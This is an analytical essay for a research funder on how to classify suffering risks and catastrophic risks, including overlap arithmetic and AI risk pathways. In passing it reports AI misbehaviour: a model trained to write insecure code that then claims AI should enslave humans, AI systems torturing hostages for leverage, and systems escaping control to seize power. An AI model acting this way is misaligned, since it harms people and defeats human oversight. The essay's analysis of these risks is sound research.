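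DiGiovanni also puts "near misses" in the agential class. Most goals an AI system could have are unrelated to suffering, but if its designers train it to reduce suffering, a small error could make it try to increase suffering instead. The system would then cause harm on purpose, although its makers intended the opposite. OpenAI once had a minor case of this kind of error, when a bug caused a language model to maximise text that people rated poorly. A funder that saw only the label "agential" might look for experts on cruelty, when preventing near misses requires software engineers.

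Baumann considers natural risks less worrying than the others, although he leaves open how likely each class is. Nobody has observed alien life, so he sees no sign that anything like wild animal suffering is common in the universe. He also sees little reason to expect a new natural source of astronomical suffering. His first argument is fairly weak, because animals on a distant planet would be very hard to detect. DiGiovanni points out that the Milky Way may contain billions of planets capable of sustaining life, and that the lack of visible alien civilisations doesn't show that these planets have no sentient inhabitants. The second argument is stronger, because any natural suffering elsewhere is probably not about to multiply, whereas a civilisation that settled space could create a great deal of new suffering.

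### Wild animals on many planets

Suppose that animals on a million planets go hungry, fall ill and eat one another. Baumann calls this a natural risk if life arose there unaided, and an incidental risk if humans brought the animals while terraforming the planets (changing them so that life from Earth could survive). The animals might live identical lives in both cases, but different people could prevent the suffering, and at different times.

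People who plan to spread wildlife can decide not to, and others can try to dissuade them or forbid it. When life arises on its own, nobody can stop the suffering from starting, and only a civilisation able to reach the planet could relieve it. DiGiovanni says such a civilisation might not help because it is indifferent, has other priorities (including a wish to leave nature undisturbed), or fears making things worse. He calls the suffering natural even if a civilisation could relieve it. Baumann likewise says in a note that if natural suffering already exists, the "risk" is that people will fail to do what they could about it.

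| What happens | Class | Who could prevent or relieve the suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Humans take animals to lifeless planets | Incidental | The settlers, and anyone who can influence or regulate them beforehand |
| Humans find planets with native animals and leave them alone | Natural | The civilisation that reaches them |
| Animals live on planets that nobody can ever reach | Natural | Probably nobody |

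Distinguishing action from omission would separate the first two rows more clearly. A machine-written abstract of Baumann's typology lists this distinction, but the 2022 text does not include it.

Preventing one class of risk may increase another. Humans would have to settle space to help animals on other planets, and that would also give them the means to cause far more suffering. DiGiovanni therefore favours making future settlers more willing to help, rather than making settlement more likely. Research on why people do or do not care about wild animals would help with this. It could also reduce the incidental risk, since settlers who cared about wild animals would have a reason not to spread them carelessly.

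### Who suffers and what people can change

Baumann also sorts risks by the beings affected: humans, other animals or artificial minds. Most of his examples concern animals and artificial minds, because he thinks risks to them are likely to be more neglected. The small research funder's fifth candidate, the suffering of artificial minds, is therefore a category on this axis and covers several mechanisms. The suffering could be incidental, if such minds are used as workers or research subjects, or agential, if they are victims of sadists or hostages in a conflict. It doesn't obviously fit in the natural class, because somebody has to make these minds.

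Combining the axes divides one vague research topic into several research programmes. For example, studying whether minds can learn without pain might help protect artificial workers, but it would not help hostages, whose captor wants them to suffer.

Baumann also distinguishes known from unknown risks. Future people might cause suffering as a side effect of something nobody has yet thought of, or cause it deliberately for unfamiliar reasons. They might even discover that the universe already contains astronomical amounts of natural suffering. A map's entry for unknown dangers could therefore be split among the three classes.

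Baumann also separates risks that people can influence from those they cannot, and advises setting the second group aside. The expansion of the universe, for example, puts some regions permanently out of reach. He notes that on some theories of rational choice, people may still affect those regions if decisions there are correlated with their own. For most funders, this distinction is a reasonable but weak filter, because Baumann counts a risk as influenceable if anyone could prevent it in principle, however difficult that would be.

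He derives questions for further research from the typology. He asks which types involve the most expected suffering, which are tractable or neglected, and which risk factors make them more likely or more severe. He also asks which measures work best against each type and whether any work against several.

DiGiovanni's discussion of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers want, shows why the last question is hard. Alignment could stop an uncontrolled system from running vast numbers of simulations that contain suffering. But it could give a malevolent person control of a powerful tool, and partial success could make near misses more likely. He concludes that alignment work is unlikely to reliably reduce suffering risks. A map that treated all suffering risks as one category would not show this conflict.

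### A map that includes present suffering

Turchin's *Mini map of s-risks* uses a different inclusion rule and sorts causes of extreme suffering into a "normal" level that already exists and a "colossal" level that might come about. The normal level covers ageing, bereavement, illness, death and the suffering of wild animals. The colossal level includes a war in which one AI system tortures humans to gain leverage over another that cares about them. It also includes more speculative entries, such as endless suffering in other possible worlds and a form of immortality in which a person remains old and dying for ever.

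Turchin then grades suffering by intensity, from a bearable but endless lack of pleasure to pain that keeps growing because someone keeps enlarging the victim's capacity to feel it. Baumann's typology has no such scale. The scope of Turchin's map is unclear, because he begins by defining suffering risks as risks of infinite future suffering but also includes ordinary illness and ageing, which are neither infinite nor in the future.

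| Scenario | Baumann's typology | Turchin's mini map | Research it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death at today's scale | Too small to count | Normal level | Medicine that slows ageing |
| Wild animals suffering on Earth now | Too small to count | Normal level | Ways to help wild animals |
| Humans spreading wildlife to other planets | Incidental | Missing | Rules for settling space |
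| Simulations that contain minds able to suffer | Incidental | Missing | Which computer programs could suffer |
| An AI system torturing people to win a dispute | Agential | Colossal level | Preventing conflict between AI systems |
| Endless suffering in other possible worlds | Probably beyond influence | Colossal level | Whether such worlds exist at all |

A reader pointed out the missing scenarios, and Turchin promised to add them. The same reader objected to counting non-existence as suffering, because a term that broad would lose most of its value. Turchin replied that suffering should be defined by what beings value and choose, not only by pain. He argued that a dead cat would defend its life if it were alive, so its non-existence is a form of suffering. This example supports the claim that death can be bad for a cat, but doesn't show that the cat suffers afterwards. An entry for non-existence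 also makes it hard to separate suffering risks from extinction.

A better argument for including present suffering is that researchers can observe it, test treatments and learn from mistakes, none of which is possible for a scenario in the far future. DiGiovanni argues for concentrating on the worst futures instead, because future people may eliminate many familiar kinds of suffering without help from anyone today, and because the worst futures could contain far more suffering than a typical one.

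Whether the second reason is enough depends on how likely the worst futures are. Suppose a typical future would contain 10 units of suffering and a worst-case future 10,000. Turning the worst case into a typical future would prevent 9,990 units, while removing all suffering from a typical future would prevent 10. If the worst case has a 1 per cent chance, averting it prevents about 100 units on average, ten times as much as removing the suffering from typical futures. If its chance is 1 in 10,000, averting it prevents about one unit on average, a tenth as much as removing the suffering from typical futures. This assumes that both projects would succeed and cost the same. A funder should therefore not use a map's definition to decide whether present suffering deserves research.

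### Mapping risk factors instead

Baumann admits that considering individual scenarios tends to be highly speculative. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, he proposes mapping the risk factors that many scenarios share. Similarly, doctors can advise a patient to stop smoking without knowing which disease the patient would otherwise get. Baumann himself compares the approach to disaster prevention, where poor governance can hinder the response.

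He names four factors. One is advanced technology, because suffering on this scale is arguably impossible without it. Another is a lack of effort to prevent suffering risks, which could result from ignorance, indifference, or competition that discourages caution. The other two are weak security and law enforcement, and polarised values that leave little room for compromise.

On security, Baumann worries about strong defences as well as strong weapons. If the distances between galaxies made invasion practically impossible, a ruler could cause any amount of suffering at home without fear of outsiders.

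Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that does well in some respects can partly make up for its failures in others. For example, even a few people who cared about suffering could achieve a lot under a government that sought fair compromises. In a simple model where each factor doubles the risk, four factors multiply it by sixteen, which is eight times the risk with one factor. The real figure is unknown, but the argument is a good reason to record how factors combine as well as listing them.

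The main advantage of focusing on risk factors is that it may help against scenarios nobody has imagined. For example, better cooperation between states would probably help whether the danger came from a new weapon, a new industry or something that doesn't have a name yet. The approach also reduces the influence of vivid stories, because funders don't have to choose between them.

The medical analogy has a serious weakness, though. Researchers learned that smoking was dangerous by comparing many people who smoked with many who did not, and nobody can compare a large number of futures. Baumann has to identify factors by reasoning about how they would lead to suffering, which means imagining at least some scenarios. A risk-factor map therefore depends less on particular scenarios, but it still needs some.

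A factor can also reduce some risks while increasing others. Baumann thinks that more compassion would reduce incidental and natural risks but might increase agential ones. He doesn't explain why, but Turchin's AI war suggests one possible reason, which is that threatening to torture hostages only works against someone who cares about them. Many factors are also too broad to guide a grant. "Advanced technology" includes most of what could make the future good, and Baumann does not propose stopping it. Other people already work on polarisation for their own reasons, as DiGiovanni notes, so a small funder may add little there.

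DiGiovanni describes a similar choice between targeted and broad measures. Targeted measures are generally less likely to backfire because they change fewer things, while broad ones depend less on a single theory of how a catastrophe would happen. It seems best for a map to keep Baumann's classes and record risk factors on a separate axis, noting which classes each factor makes better or worse.

### How two research centres choose their work

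The Center for Reducing Suffering has a broad agenda. According to its *About us* page, its main long-term priority is to avoid astronomical amounts of intense suffering, and its concern extends to wild animals, invertebrates and potentially sentient artificial beings. Its research questions cover three main areas: moral views that give priority to suffering, the overall strategic situation, and promising interventions. The centre treats choosing the best questions within each area as ongoing work.

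In late 2025, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) said a key research priority was to understand suffering risks and find ways to prevent them. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) also included plans for new work on these risks and on ethics in 2026, along with a fellowship for newcomers. The centre doesn't restrict itself to one of Baumann's classes, which fits his view that most of the risk may come from unknown scenarios. However, it had the equivalent of only about five full-time staff, too few to study every class in depth.

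In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk says it is mainly concerned with the deliberate creation of suffering by powerful AI, which corresponds to Baumann's agential class. An earlier agenda, which Taylor describes in *Measurement Research Agenda*, concentrated on suffering caused by conflict between AI systems. The newer agenda adds motives that can exist without a conflict, such as spite, sadism and a desire to punish, so the centre now covers more of the agential subtypes.

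Within that class, its researchers use a risk-factor approach. They say no particular path to catastrophe seems especially likely, so it is hard to work backwards from a scenario to a research project. Instead, they look for properties that would make an AI system more likely to cause suffering in many scenarios. They currently study "personas", bundles of traits that tend to occur together in a language model. In one experiment listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The experiment shows that narrow training can produce harmful behaviour elsewhere, but it does not show that a powerful system would cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

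The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the centre has narrowed this work to malevolent personas. Its other research programme deals with "safe Pareto improvements". *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines these as changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, two AI systems might agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, which could make conflict less destructive without changing which side was stronger. The personas programme therefore covers sadism, spite and retribution, while the bargaining programme covers conflict and threats.

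Categories only partly explain these choices. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it wanted research that outsiders could easily understand, and closer relationships with AI companies and government safety institutes. It also studies whether its own measures could backfire, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Staff once published a ranked list of questions with priority scores out of ten, but the centre now marks it as out of date. Since June 2026, the centre has supported affiliated researchers on topics outside its two programmes.

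Neither programme focuses on artificial minds that suffer as a side effect of work, research or entertainment. The funder might find a gap there, particularly as 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing suffering risks. But some researchers study the welfare of AI systems without calling it work on suffering risks, so the funder should check their research before concluding that nobody is working on the problem.

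## Dealing with risks that overlap

If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus, the resulting catastrophe would belong under both pandemics and AI. A funder that filed it under only one heading would underrate the other danger, but filing it under both might lead the funder to count the same catastrophe twice. Even careful taxonomies have this problem. The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks acknowledges that its categories overlap, and in Baumann's taxonomy, the suffering of wild animals on distant planets can be a natural or an incidental risk, depending on how the animals got there.

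### Four kinds of overlap

The designed virus is one scenario with several causes, including the AI system and the disease, and work on either might have prevented it. Filing the scenario under both headings is correct as long as nobody adds the risks under the two headings together.

A different problem arises when one risk makes another more likely. A war could leave a country unable to contain its next disease outbreak. Even the fear of war can do harm, because states that expect to fight each other cooperate less and build more weapons. If one of those weapons later causes an accident without a war, a map that labels only events will omit the part that rivalry played. A better map would show such an influence as an arrow from one risk to another, with a rough estimate of its strength.

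Overlap can also come from mixing categories at different levels, such as causes and outcomes, in one list. The small research funder lists both AI takeover, which is a cause, and permanent tyranny, which is an outcome. If an AI system seized power and ruled for ever, the scenario would fit both entries even though it is a single danger. Aird avoids this in his collection of classification schemes by including only those that describe pathways and treating schemes that sort by outcome as a separate matter. The funder can avoid it by classifying each scenario by cause on one axis and by outcome on another.

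Finally, several risks can depend on the same condition. Poor cooperation between states could make a pandemic harder to contain, a war harder to prevent and a race to build AI harder to slow down. These catastrophes might have no event in common, so a mapmaker would be right to count them separately. Their probabilities would still not be independent, because all three would rise if cooperation broke down. As with suffering risks, the mapmaker can record the shared condition as a risk factor on a separate axis.

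### Seven paths to catastrophe

An invented example shows how much the treatment of overlap can matter. Suppose that only pandemics, AI and war, alone or in combination, could cause a global catastrophe this century. That gives seven mutually exclusive paths, meaning that at most one of them happens.

| Path | What might happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic only | A deadly virus passes from wild animals to people | 3% |
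| AI only | An AI system escapes its owners' control and seizes power | 5% |
| War only | A nuclear war causes a nuclear winter | 2% |
| AI and pandemic | Terrorists use an AI system to design a virus | 3% |
| AI and war | A state at war gives an AI system control of its weapons, and the system turns them on everyone | 2% |
| Pandemic and war | A war destroys the health services that would have contained an outbreak | 1% |
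| All three | A state at war uses an AI system to design a virus, which spreads around the world | 1% |

The paths are mutually exclusive, so the chance of a catastrophe is the sum of their probabilities, 17 per cent. A typical risk map would show only the three categories. Pandemics appear in four paths, with a combined chance of 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 per cent. The same sum is 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 11 per cent for AI and 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 per cent for war. A reader who added the three categories would get 25 per cent, nearly one and a half times the true figure.

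Inclusion and exclusion, a standard method in probability, reconciles the two totals. Start with 25 and subtract the chance that each pair of causes occurs together, including the path that involves all three. This is 4 per cent for AI and pandemic, 3 for AI and war, and 2 for pandemic and war. The path with all three causes was in the original sum three times, and subtracting the pairs has now removed it three times, so its 1 per cent has to go back in:

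25 − (4 + 3 + 2) + 1 = 17

Single-label coding, which puts each path in exactly one category, also gives the right total. It needs a rule for paths with several causes. One rule is to use the final cause, the one that directly kills people. In this example, AI comes after war and a pandemic always comes last, so all four paths with a pandemic count as pandemics. Another rule is to use the first cause, which is war if the path includes it, otherwise AI, and a pandemic only if the path includes neither. The mapmaker can instead split each path equally among its causes, so that AI and pandemics each get 1.5 of the 3 points for the virus designed by terrorists.

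| Category | Every path that includes it | Final cause only | First cause only | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5.3 |
| AI | 11 | 7 | 8 | 7.8 |
| War | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Sum | 25 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Pandemics are the largest risk under the final-cause rule and the smallest under the first-cause rule. War is three times as large under one rule as under the other. The columns describe the same world and differ only in the classification rule, so a funder that ranked its candidates by a single-label map might be relying on that rule without knowing it.

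Both rules are reasonable for some purposes. A health ministry preparing hospitals needs to know how often a catastrophe ends in a pandemic, whatever started it. Diplomats trying to stop the first step would find the other column more useful. Equal splitting doesn't correspond to anything the ministry or the diplomats could do, though it looks like a fair compromise.

### What the overlapping totals measure

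The column that adds up to 25 is the most useful one for a funder choosing a single cause to work on. If every cause in a path is necessary for it to end in catastrophe, eliminating pandemics would avert all four paths that involve one. This would cut the total from 17 to 9 per cent, a reduction of 8 points, which is the category's total. Eliminating AI would avert 11 points and eliminating war would avert 6. Each figure is correct by itself, but adding them would count paths with more than one cause more than once.

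Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a disease as the result of a sufficient cause made up of several component causes. Removing any component stops that combination from producing the disease. They point out that the strength of one component therefore depends on how common the others are. The same is true of the virus designed with AI, because removing AI would avert fewer such attacks if there were hardly any terrorists.

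Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, give the example of smoking and asbestos. Eliminating smoking would prevent the cases caused by smoking without asbestos and the cases that needed both. Eliminating asbestos would also prevent the cases that needed both, so these count towards both figures, which can add up to more than the total number of cases. The same overlap occurs in the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international comparison of causes of ill health. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* estimates the effect of removing each risk factor while leaving the others unchanged, and warns that the results for cardiovascular disease can add up to more than 100 per cent. In the seven-path example, eliminating pandemics would avert 47 per cent of the risk, eliminating AI 65 per cent and eliminating war 35 per cent,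 a total of 147 per cent.

When the shares add up to more than 100 per cent, some catastrophes have more than one cause and so could be prevented in more than one way. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study of tobacco, makes this point about disease. In the example, 7 of the 17 points come from paths with more than one cause. A funder that cannot do anything about war might still avert some of those catastrophes by working on AI or pandemics.

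The single-label columns also show how much risk is averted when causes are eliminated one after another, an approach discussed in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020). Eliminating pandemics first averts 8 points. Eliminating AI next averts another 7, because the paths that combined AI with a pandemic are already gone, and eliminating war averts the last 2. These are the final-cause figures. Eliminating war first, then AI, then pandemics averts 6, 8 and 3 points, which are the first-cause figures. The order changes how much credit each cause gets but not the total.

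This is useful if other people are already working on one of the causes. Suppose a rich government were certain to eliminate the danger from pandemics. Eliminating AI risk would then avert 7 further points, so the funder should use 7 rather than 11 in its comparison. Most funders expect other work to succeed only partly, so the right figure for them is between 7 and 11.

Ferguson and colleagues also average the effect of each factor over every possible order of removal. Three causes can be removed in six orders, in which pandemics account for 8, 8, 6, 4, 3 and 3 points. The average is 5.3, the same as the equal share. Such averages divide credit fairly among several teams, but they can mislead a funder choosing one problem. If one cause acts alone in paths worth 5 points, and another shares paths worth 6 points with a partner, their equal shares are 5 and 3, although eliminating the second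 cause would avert more.

The averages also take more work to calculate for longer lists. Ferguson and colleagues applied their method to ten risk factors for stroke, which can be removed in 3,628,800 orders. They take a random sample of orders instead of using them all, and in earlier work they recommended sampling at least 1,000.

Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, split the total according to a single causal order, much as a strict labelling rule does. This works well when researchers agree which cause comes first. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* instead gives each combination of causes its own weight, with the weights adding up to 100 per cent. The table of seven paths does the same for catastrophes. It is longer than a table of three categories, but readers can work out all the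 other columns from it.

### When removing a cause has other effects

The assumption that each cause is necessary will often be wrong. Terrorists who couldn't get help from an AI system might hire a biologist instead. If they would have succeeded anyway in a third of the cases, eliminating AI would avert only 2 of the 3 points for that path, and 10 points altogether instead of 11. A mapmaker can reduce this problem by labelling a scenario "AI" only if the catastrophe would probably not have happened without AI. Otherwise the label will also cover catastrophes in which AI was used but made little difference.

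Removing one cause can also change the others. In an example from Ferguson and colleagues, a better diet prevents some strokes directly but also lowers blood pressure, so treating blood pressure afterwards prevents fewer strokes. Earlier methods usually accounted for the strokes already prevented but not for the change in blood pressure.

The equivalent for catastrophes is one risk raising another. If states no longer feared war, they might develop AI more carefully. If this lowered the chance of the path with AI alone from 5 to 4 per cent, eliminating the danger of war would avert 7 percentage points, although the paths that include a war total only 6. The category total for war leaves out the extra point because the AI-alone path includes no war. Eliminating AI, by contrast, could avert less than its category total if a world without advanced AI developed vaccines more slowly.

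### Measuring risk factors by removal

To compare existential risks with conditions that could never destroy humanity's potential by themselves, Ord asks how much the total existential risk would fall if each were removed. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview about his book, he imagines pressing a button that would rule out war between great powers for the next hundred years, and guesses that the total risk would fall by about a tenth. Since he puts that total at one in six, the threat of great-power war accounts for about one in 60, or between one and two percentage points.

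People can make the same comparison for anything, including things that reduce risk. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines an existential security factor as something that makes an existential catastrophe less likely, and Ord suggests that better education might be one. The method puts very different problems on a single scale. Ord thinks asteroids pose far less than a 1 per cent risk over a century, so by this measure a diplomat who eases tension between two great powers is working on a larger problem than an astronomer who looks for asteroids. Yet he suspects that many effective altruists would more readily see the astronomer as one of their own.

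*Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) compares great power war to tobacco, which kills people through several diseases. The comparison explains why a risk factor matters but, as with Baumann's risk factors, gives little help in measuring it, so Ord has to rely on his own judgement.

Ord says that the contributions of risk factors do not have to add up to the total, because the factors overlap. The effect of pressing a second button would depend on whether somebody had already pressed the first. The three categories in the invented example add up to 25 for the same reason. Subtracting Ord's figure for war from one in six therefore does not give the risk from everything else.

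*A critique of The Precipice* praises the mathematics in Ord's book but objects that he gives readers several ways to judge a risk's importance without explaining how to combine them. In a hypothetical example, one person prioritises AI because it has the highest probability and might give no warning, while another prioritises nuclear war because it could happen sooner and might leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers.

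The removal test can settle part of this dispute. Nuclear war's effect on other dangers doesn't need a separate, arbitrary weight, because it belongs in the estimate of what eliminating war would avert. In the seven-path example, war alone accounts for 2 points and war as a contributor for another 4, so the fair comparison is 6 points for war against 11 for AI. But the test doesn't determine how much weight to give a danger's timing or the lack of warning, so the two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about those weights.

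Ord also worries that people could use the idea to justify work they already wanted to do, since almost every respectable cause affects existential risk a little. A large risk factor may also be so broad that one more project hardly changes it. If a project reduced the threat of great-power war by a thousandth, total risk would fall by less than 0.002 percentage points on Ord's estimate. Reducing a neglected risk of 0.1 per cent by a tenth would lower total risk by 0.01 points, more than five times as much. The removal test measures the size of a problem, so a funder still has to find out how much of it a grant could remove.

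### How likely are combined catastrophes?

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, suspects that people overestimate the chance of several disasters striking at once, because extra details make a story more vivid. Ord isn't sure, but he points out that the probabilities shrink quickly. If two unrelated events each have a one in 100 chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000. A combination matters only if the events are much more likely to occur together than chance would suggest, or if one greatly increases the risk from the other.

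The invented example assumes a strong connection of this kind. It gives AI and pandemic catastrophes chances of 11 and 8 per cent, and a 4 per cent chance that both happen. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.11 × 0.08, or about 0.9 per cent. The 4 per cent figure could be reasonable if AI systems made it much easier to create pandemics, but it would be far too high if the two disasters were unrelated.

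Ord applies similar reasoning to climate change. He puts the chance that a natural pandemic causes extinction at about one in 10,000 per century. He then considers a one in 20 chance of extreme warming that would multiply some other danger by ten. If that danger were natural pandemics, warming would add a one in 20 chance of a further 9 in 10,000 risk, or about 0.0045 percentage points. That would raise the risk from natural pandemics by 45%, but it is a small part of the total existential risk, which Ord puts at one in six.

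A much weaker effect on a larger risk could matter more. Ord thinks that the strain even moderate climate change puts on governments might raise the biggest risks, such as AI or engineered pandemics, by something like a tenth. If one of these risks were 10 per cent, it would rise by one percentage point, more than 200 times the effect on natural pandemics. Researchers looking for important interactions should therefore start with the largest risks and ask what makes them worse.

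He guesses that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 per cent as a risk factor. He says that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge think it is a much bigger danger, largely because they give more weight to risk factors and the collapse of civilisation. He admits that he has struggled to construct a convincing combination of risks and that few people have seriously tried. His arithmetic is a good reason to ask for numbers when someone describes a chain of disasters, but it doesn't rule out strong interactions.

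### Finding the total without knowing the overlap

A funder will usually have estimates for broad categories but no information about the paths inside them. It can still put limits on the chance of at least one catastrophe. This chance is at least as high as the largest estimate and no higher than the sum of the estimates, or 100 per cent if the sum exceeds that.

In the invented example, the lower limit is 11 per cent, which would be the total if every path that involved a pandemic or a war also involved AI. The upper limit is 25 per cent, which would be the total if no path had more than one cause. If the three risks were instead 60, 50 and 40 per cent, their sum would be 150, so the limits would be 60 and 100.

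A common shortcut is to assume that the risks are independent and multiply the chances of avoiding each one:

1 − (0.92 × 0.89 × 0.94) = 0.23

The result is 23 per cent, but the true total is 17. Nutrition researchers use the same formula in *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* to combine the effects of different foods, because adding them would overestimate the total. They warn that the formula can still give too high an answer if the same people tend to eat badly in several ways. Catastrophes with common causes present a similar problem. Independence is a specific claim about the world, not a neutral assumption between the two limits, and shared risk factors such as poor international cooperation make it doubtful.

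When all the risks are small and independent, adding their probabilities gives nearly the right total. In an online discussion of a study by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, Elga agreed that how the risks combine makes very little difference if all of them are very close to zero. Another participant thought that even 10 per cent was small enough. The chance that at least one of two independent 10 per cent risks occurs is 19 per cent. Adding them gives 20, an error much smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of existential risk. But if the two risks always occurred together, that chance would be 10 per cent, half the sum, and it would still be half the sum if both risks were smaller.

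Asking experts about even one overlap can narrow the limits considerably. If they put the chance of a catastrophe involving both AI and a pandemic at 4 per cent, the chance of one involving either is 11 + 8 − 4 = 15 per cent. War can add between 0 and 6 points, so the total must lie between 15 and 21 per cent, a range of 6 points instead of 14. Mapmakers who survey experts should therefore ask about the biggest pairs as well as the separate categories.

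### One label or several

The easiest remedy is a strict rule that gives each scenario a single label. Each scenario then needs only one decision, the categories can be summed without double counting, and readers can follow the map easily. The rule should depend on how people will use the categories. Ord's separation of natural risks from human-made ones is a good example. Humans have survived around 2,000 centuries of natural hazards, which is strong evidence that the risk from these hazards is low. That record is less reassuring about pandemics, because human activity may have made them more dangerous, so he doesn't class them as natural even when the virus comes from an animal. His natural category therefore contains only the risks to which the argument from survival applies.

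Even a sensible rule hides information. Once a mapmaker has filed the AI-designed virus under pandemics, a reader cannot see that AI safety work could have prevented it. An extra category for mixed causes would not solve the problem. In the seven-path example it would hold 7 per cent, more than any single cause acting alone, and the funder could not use it to decide whom to hire.

A mapmaker who uses several labels records every necessary cause, so each category's total measures how much risk removing that cause would avert. This takes more work because someone has to judge whether each cause was necessary, and people may disagree. Readers will also be tempted to add the category totals, so the mapmaker should print the overall total next to them and explain why their sum differs from it. The breadth of each category also matters, because a broad one such as "AI" will include more paths than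 a narrow one such as "AI-assisted cyberattacks".

### Describing a risk on several axes

Multi-axis classification works best when risks overlap because a list mixes causes, mechanisms and outcomes. The funder's five candidates would become one axis for causes, including pandemics, AI and war, and another for outcomes, including extinction, collapse, tyranny and mass suffering. Nuclear winter would go on a third axis for mechanisms. An AI takeover that ended in tyranny would then have one position on each axis, so nobody would need to choose a single entry for it.

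In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin goes further and describes six AI risks on seven dimensions. The risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. The dimensions are:

- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause harm.
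- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want.
- **Entity:** whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent causes the harm or several do so by interacting.
- **Linearity:** whether the harm follows a simple chain or involves feedback and cascading failures.
- **Reach:** whether the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity or spills over to others.
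- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect.

Chin links each value to possible precautions. For deliberate harm, a company could check who its customers are. For harm caused by several agents, researchers could map how the agents interact. A precaution may then work for every risk with the same value, including risks nobody has described in detail.

The scheme also shows the limits of adding more axes. Weapons and cyberattacks differ on only one of the seven dimensions, entity, although biologists and computer security experts would need to do quite different work on them. Nine of the 42 values in Chin's summary are "variable", which gives a funder little guidance. Some of the others are debatable. For example, Chin classes weapons of mass destruction as a risk whose effects mostly stay with the people involved, but a released virus would harm billions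 of uninvolved people.

The dimensions also don't stop risks from overlapping. They can separate a cause from an outcome, but a risk can still have more than one cause. Chin describes a race to build AI that leads an authoritarian government to launch an AI-assisted cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons. This scenario combines geopolitical conflict with a cyberattack, so its position on several dimensions depends on which part the mapmaker chooses to classify.

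### Following the causal pathway

Chin's other method deals with combined causes more directly. For each of the six risks, a flowchart follows one scenario from the hazard to the harm. In the biological example, a company develops and releases an AI tool for designing biological molecules. A malicious person uses it to design a disease agent, then produces and releases the agent, and people fall ill. The AI risk and the pandemic risk appear at different points on the same path, so there is no need to classify the scenario as one or the other. AI developers could limit what the tool can do, and public health officials could make the resulting pandemic less likely or less severe.

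The best point to intervene along a pathway also differs between risks. For a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, Chin puts most precautions at the start, since it may be too late to act afterwards. In the example of gradual loss of control, AI systems displace workers until many people can no longer afford basic necessities. Stopping this at the start is hard because people want capable AI, so most precautions come later and concern how society distributes income and work. For a war that follows a race to build AI, the most relevant precautions are diplomatic.

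Each flowchart is detailed but covers only one scenario, and Chin acknowledges that other plausible ones are missing. The scenario for a sudden takeover comes from a work of fiction. None of the flowcharts includes probabilities, so a funder can see where it might interrupt a path but not whether the path is likely enough to justify funding. Pathways are therefore most useful after a simpler map has identified a few large overlaps.

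### Building a network

A flowchart with a clear beginning and end cannot easily represent risks that reinforce one another. Jehn and colleagues report that some critics of studying hazards one at a time have turned to neighbouring fields. Researchers on systemic risk study how a failure in one part of a system can spread through its connections until it endangers the whole system. Researchers on polycrisis study how crises in different systems, such as food, finance and security, make one another worse.

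Chin describes how US share prices fell sharply on 6 May 2010, briefly wiping out almost a trillion dollars in value, and recovered in less than half an hour. Investigators traced the fall to one large sell order and the high-speed trading programs that reacted to it. Neither the order nor any one program would look like a catastrophe on a list of hazards, so the event is hard to understand by considering each separately. The danger came from how they responded to one another, and it had built up over years as automated trading spread.

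A network can include such interactions, but the number of possible links grows quickly. Counting both directions, three risks have six possible links, ten have 90 and twenty have 380. Few of these links will have good evidence behind them. Ferguson and colleagues could estimate the links between risk factors for stroke because they had data on patients and healthy people from 32 countries. They also had to assume that causal influence ran only one way, from behaviour to physiology to early disease. Researchers on catastrophic risk have no comparable data, and the feedback loops that interest them violate that assumption.

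Mapmakers also need a rule for leaving out weak links. Jehn and colleagues used one in their network of the research literature, which connects two documents if they cite the same sources. They dropped documents whose only connection to the rest was a single shared reference, because these cluttered the data. Someone making a network of risks could likewise omit any arrow that would change a probability by less than, say, a tenth. This cut-off would be arbitrary, and many weak links can add up, but readers could see the cut-off and dispute it.

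### Choosing a remedy on a small budget

A complete table of exclusive paths would answer most of the funder's questions, but it soon becomes impractical as the number of causes grows. Three causes produce seven combinations, five produce 31 and ten produce 1,023. Nobody could give meaningful estimates for a thousand paths, most of which would be extremely unlikely.

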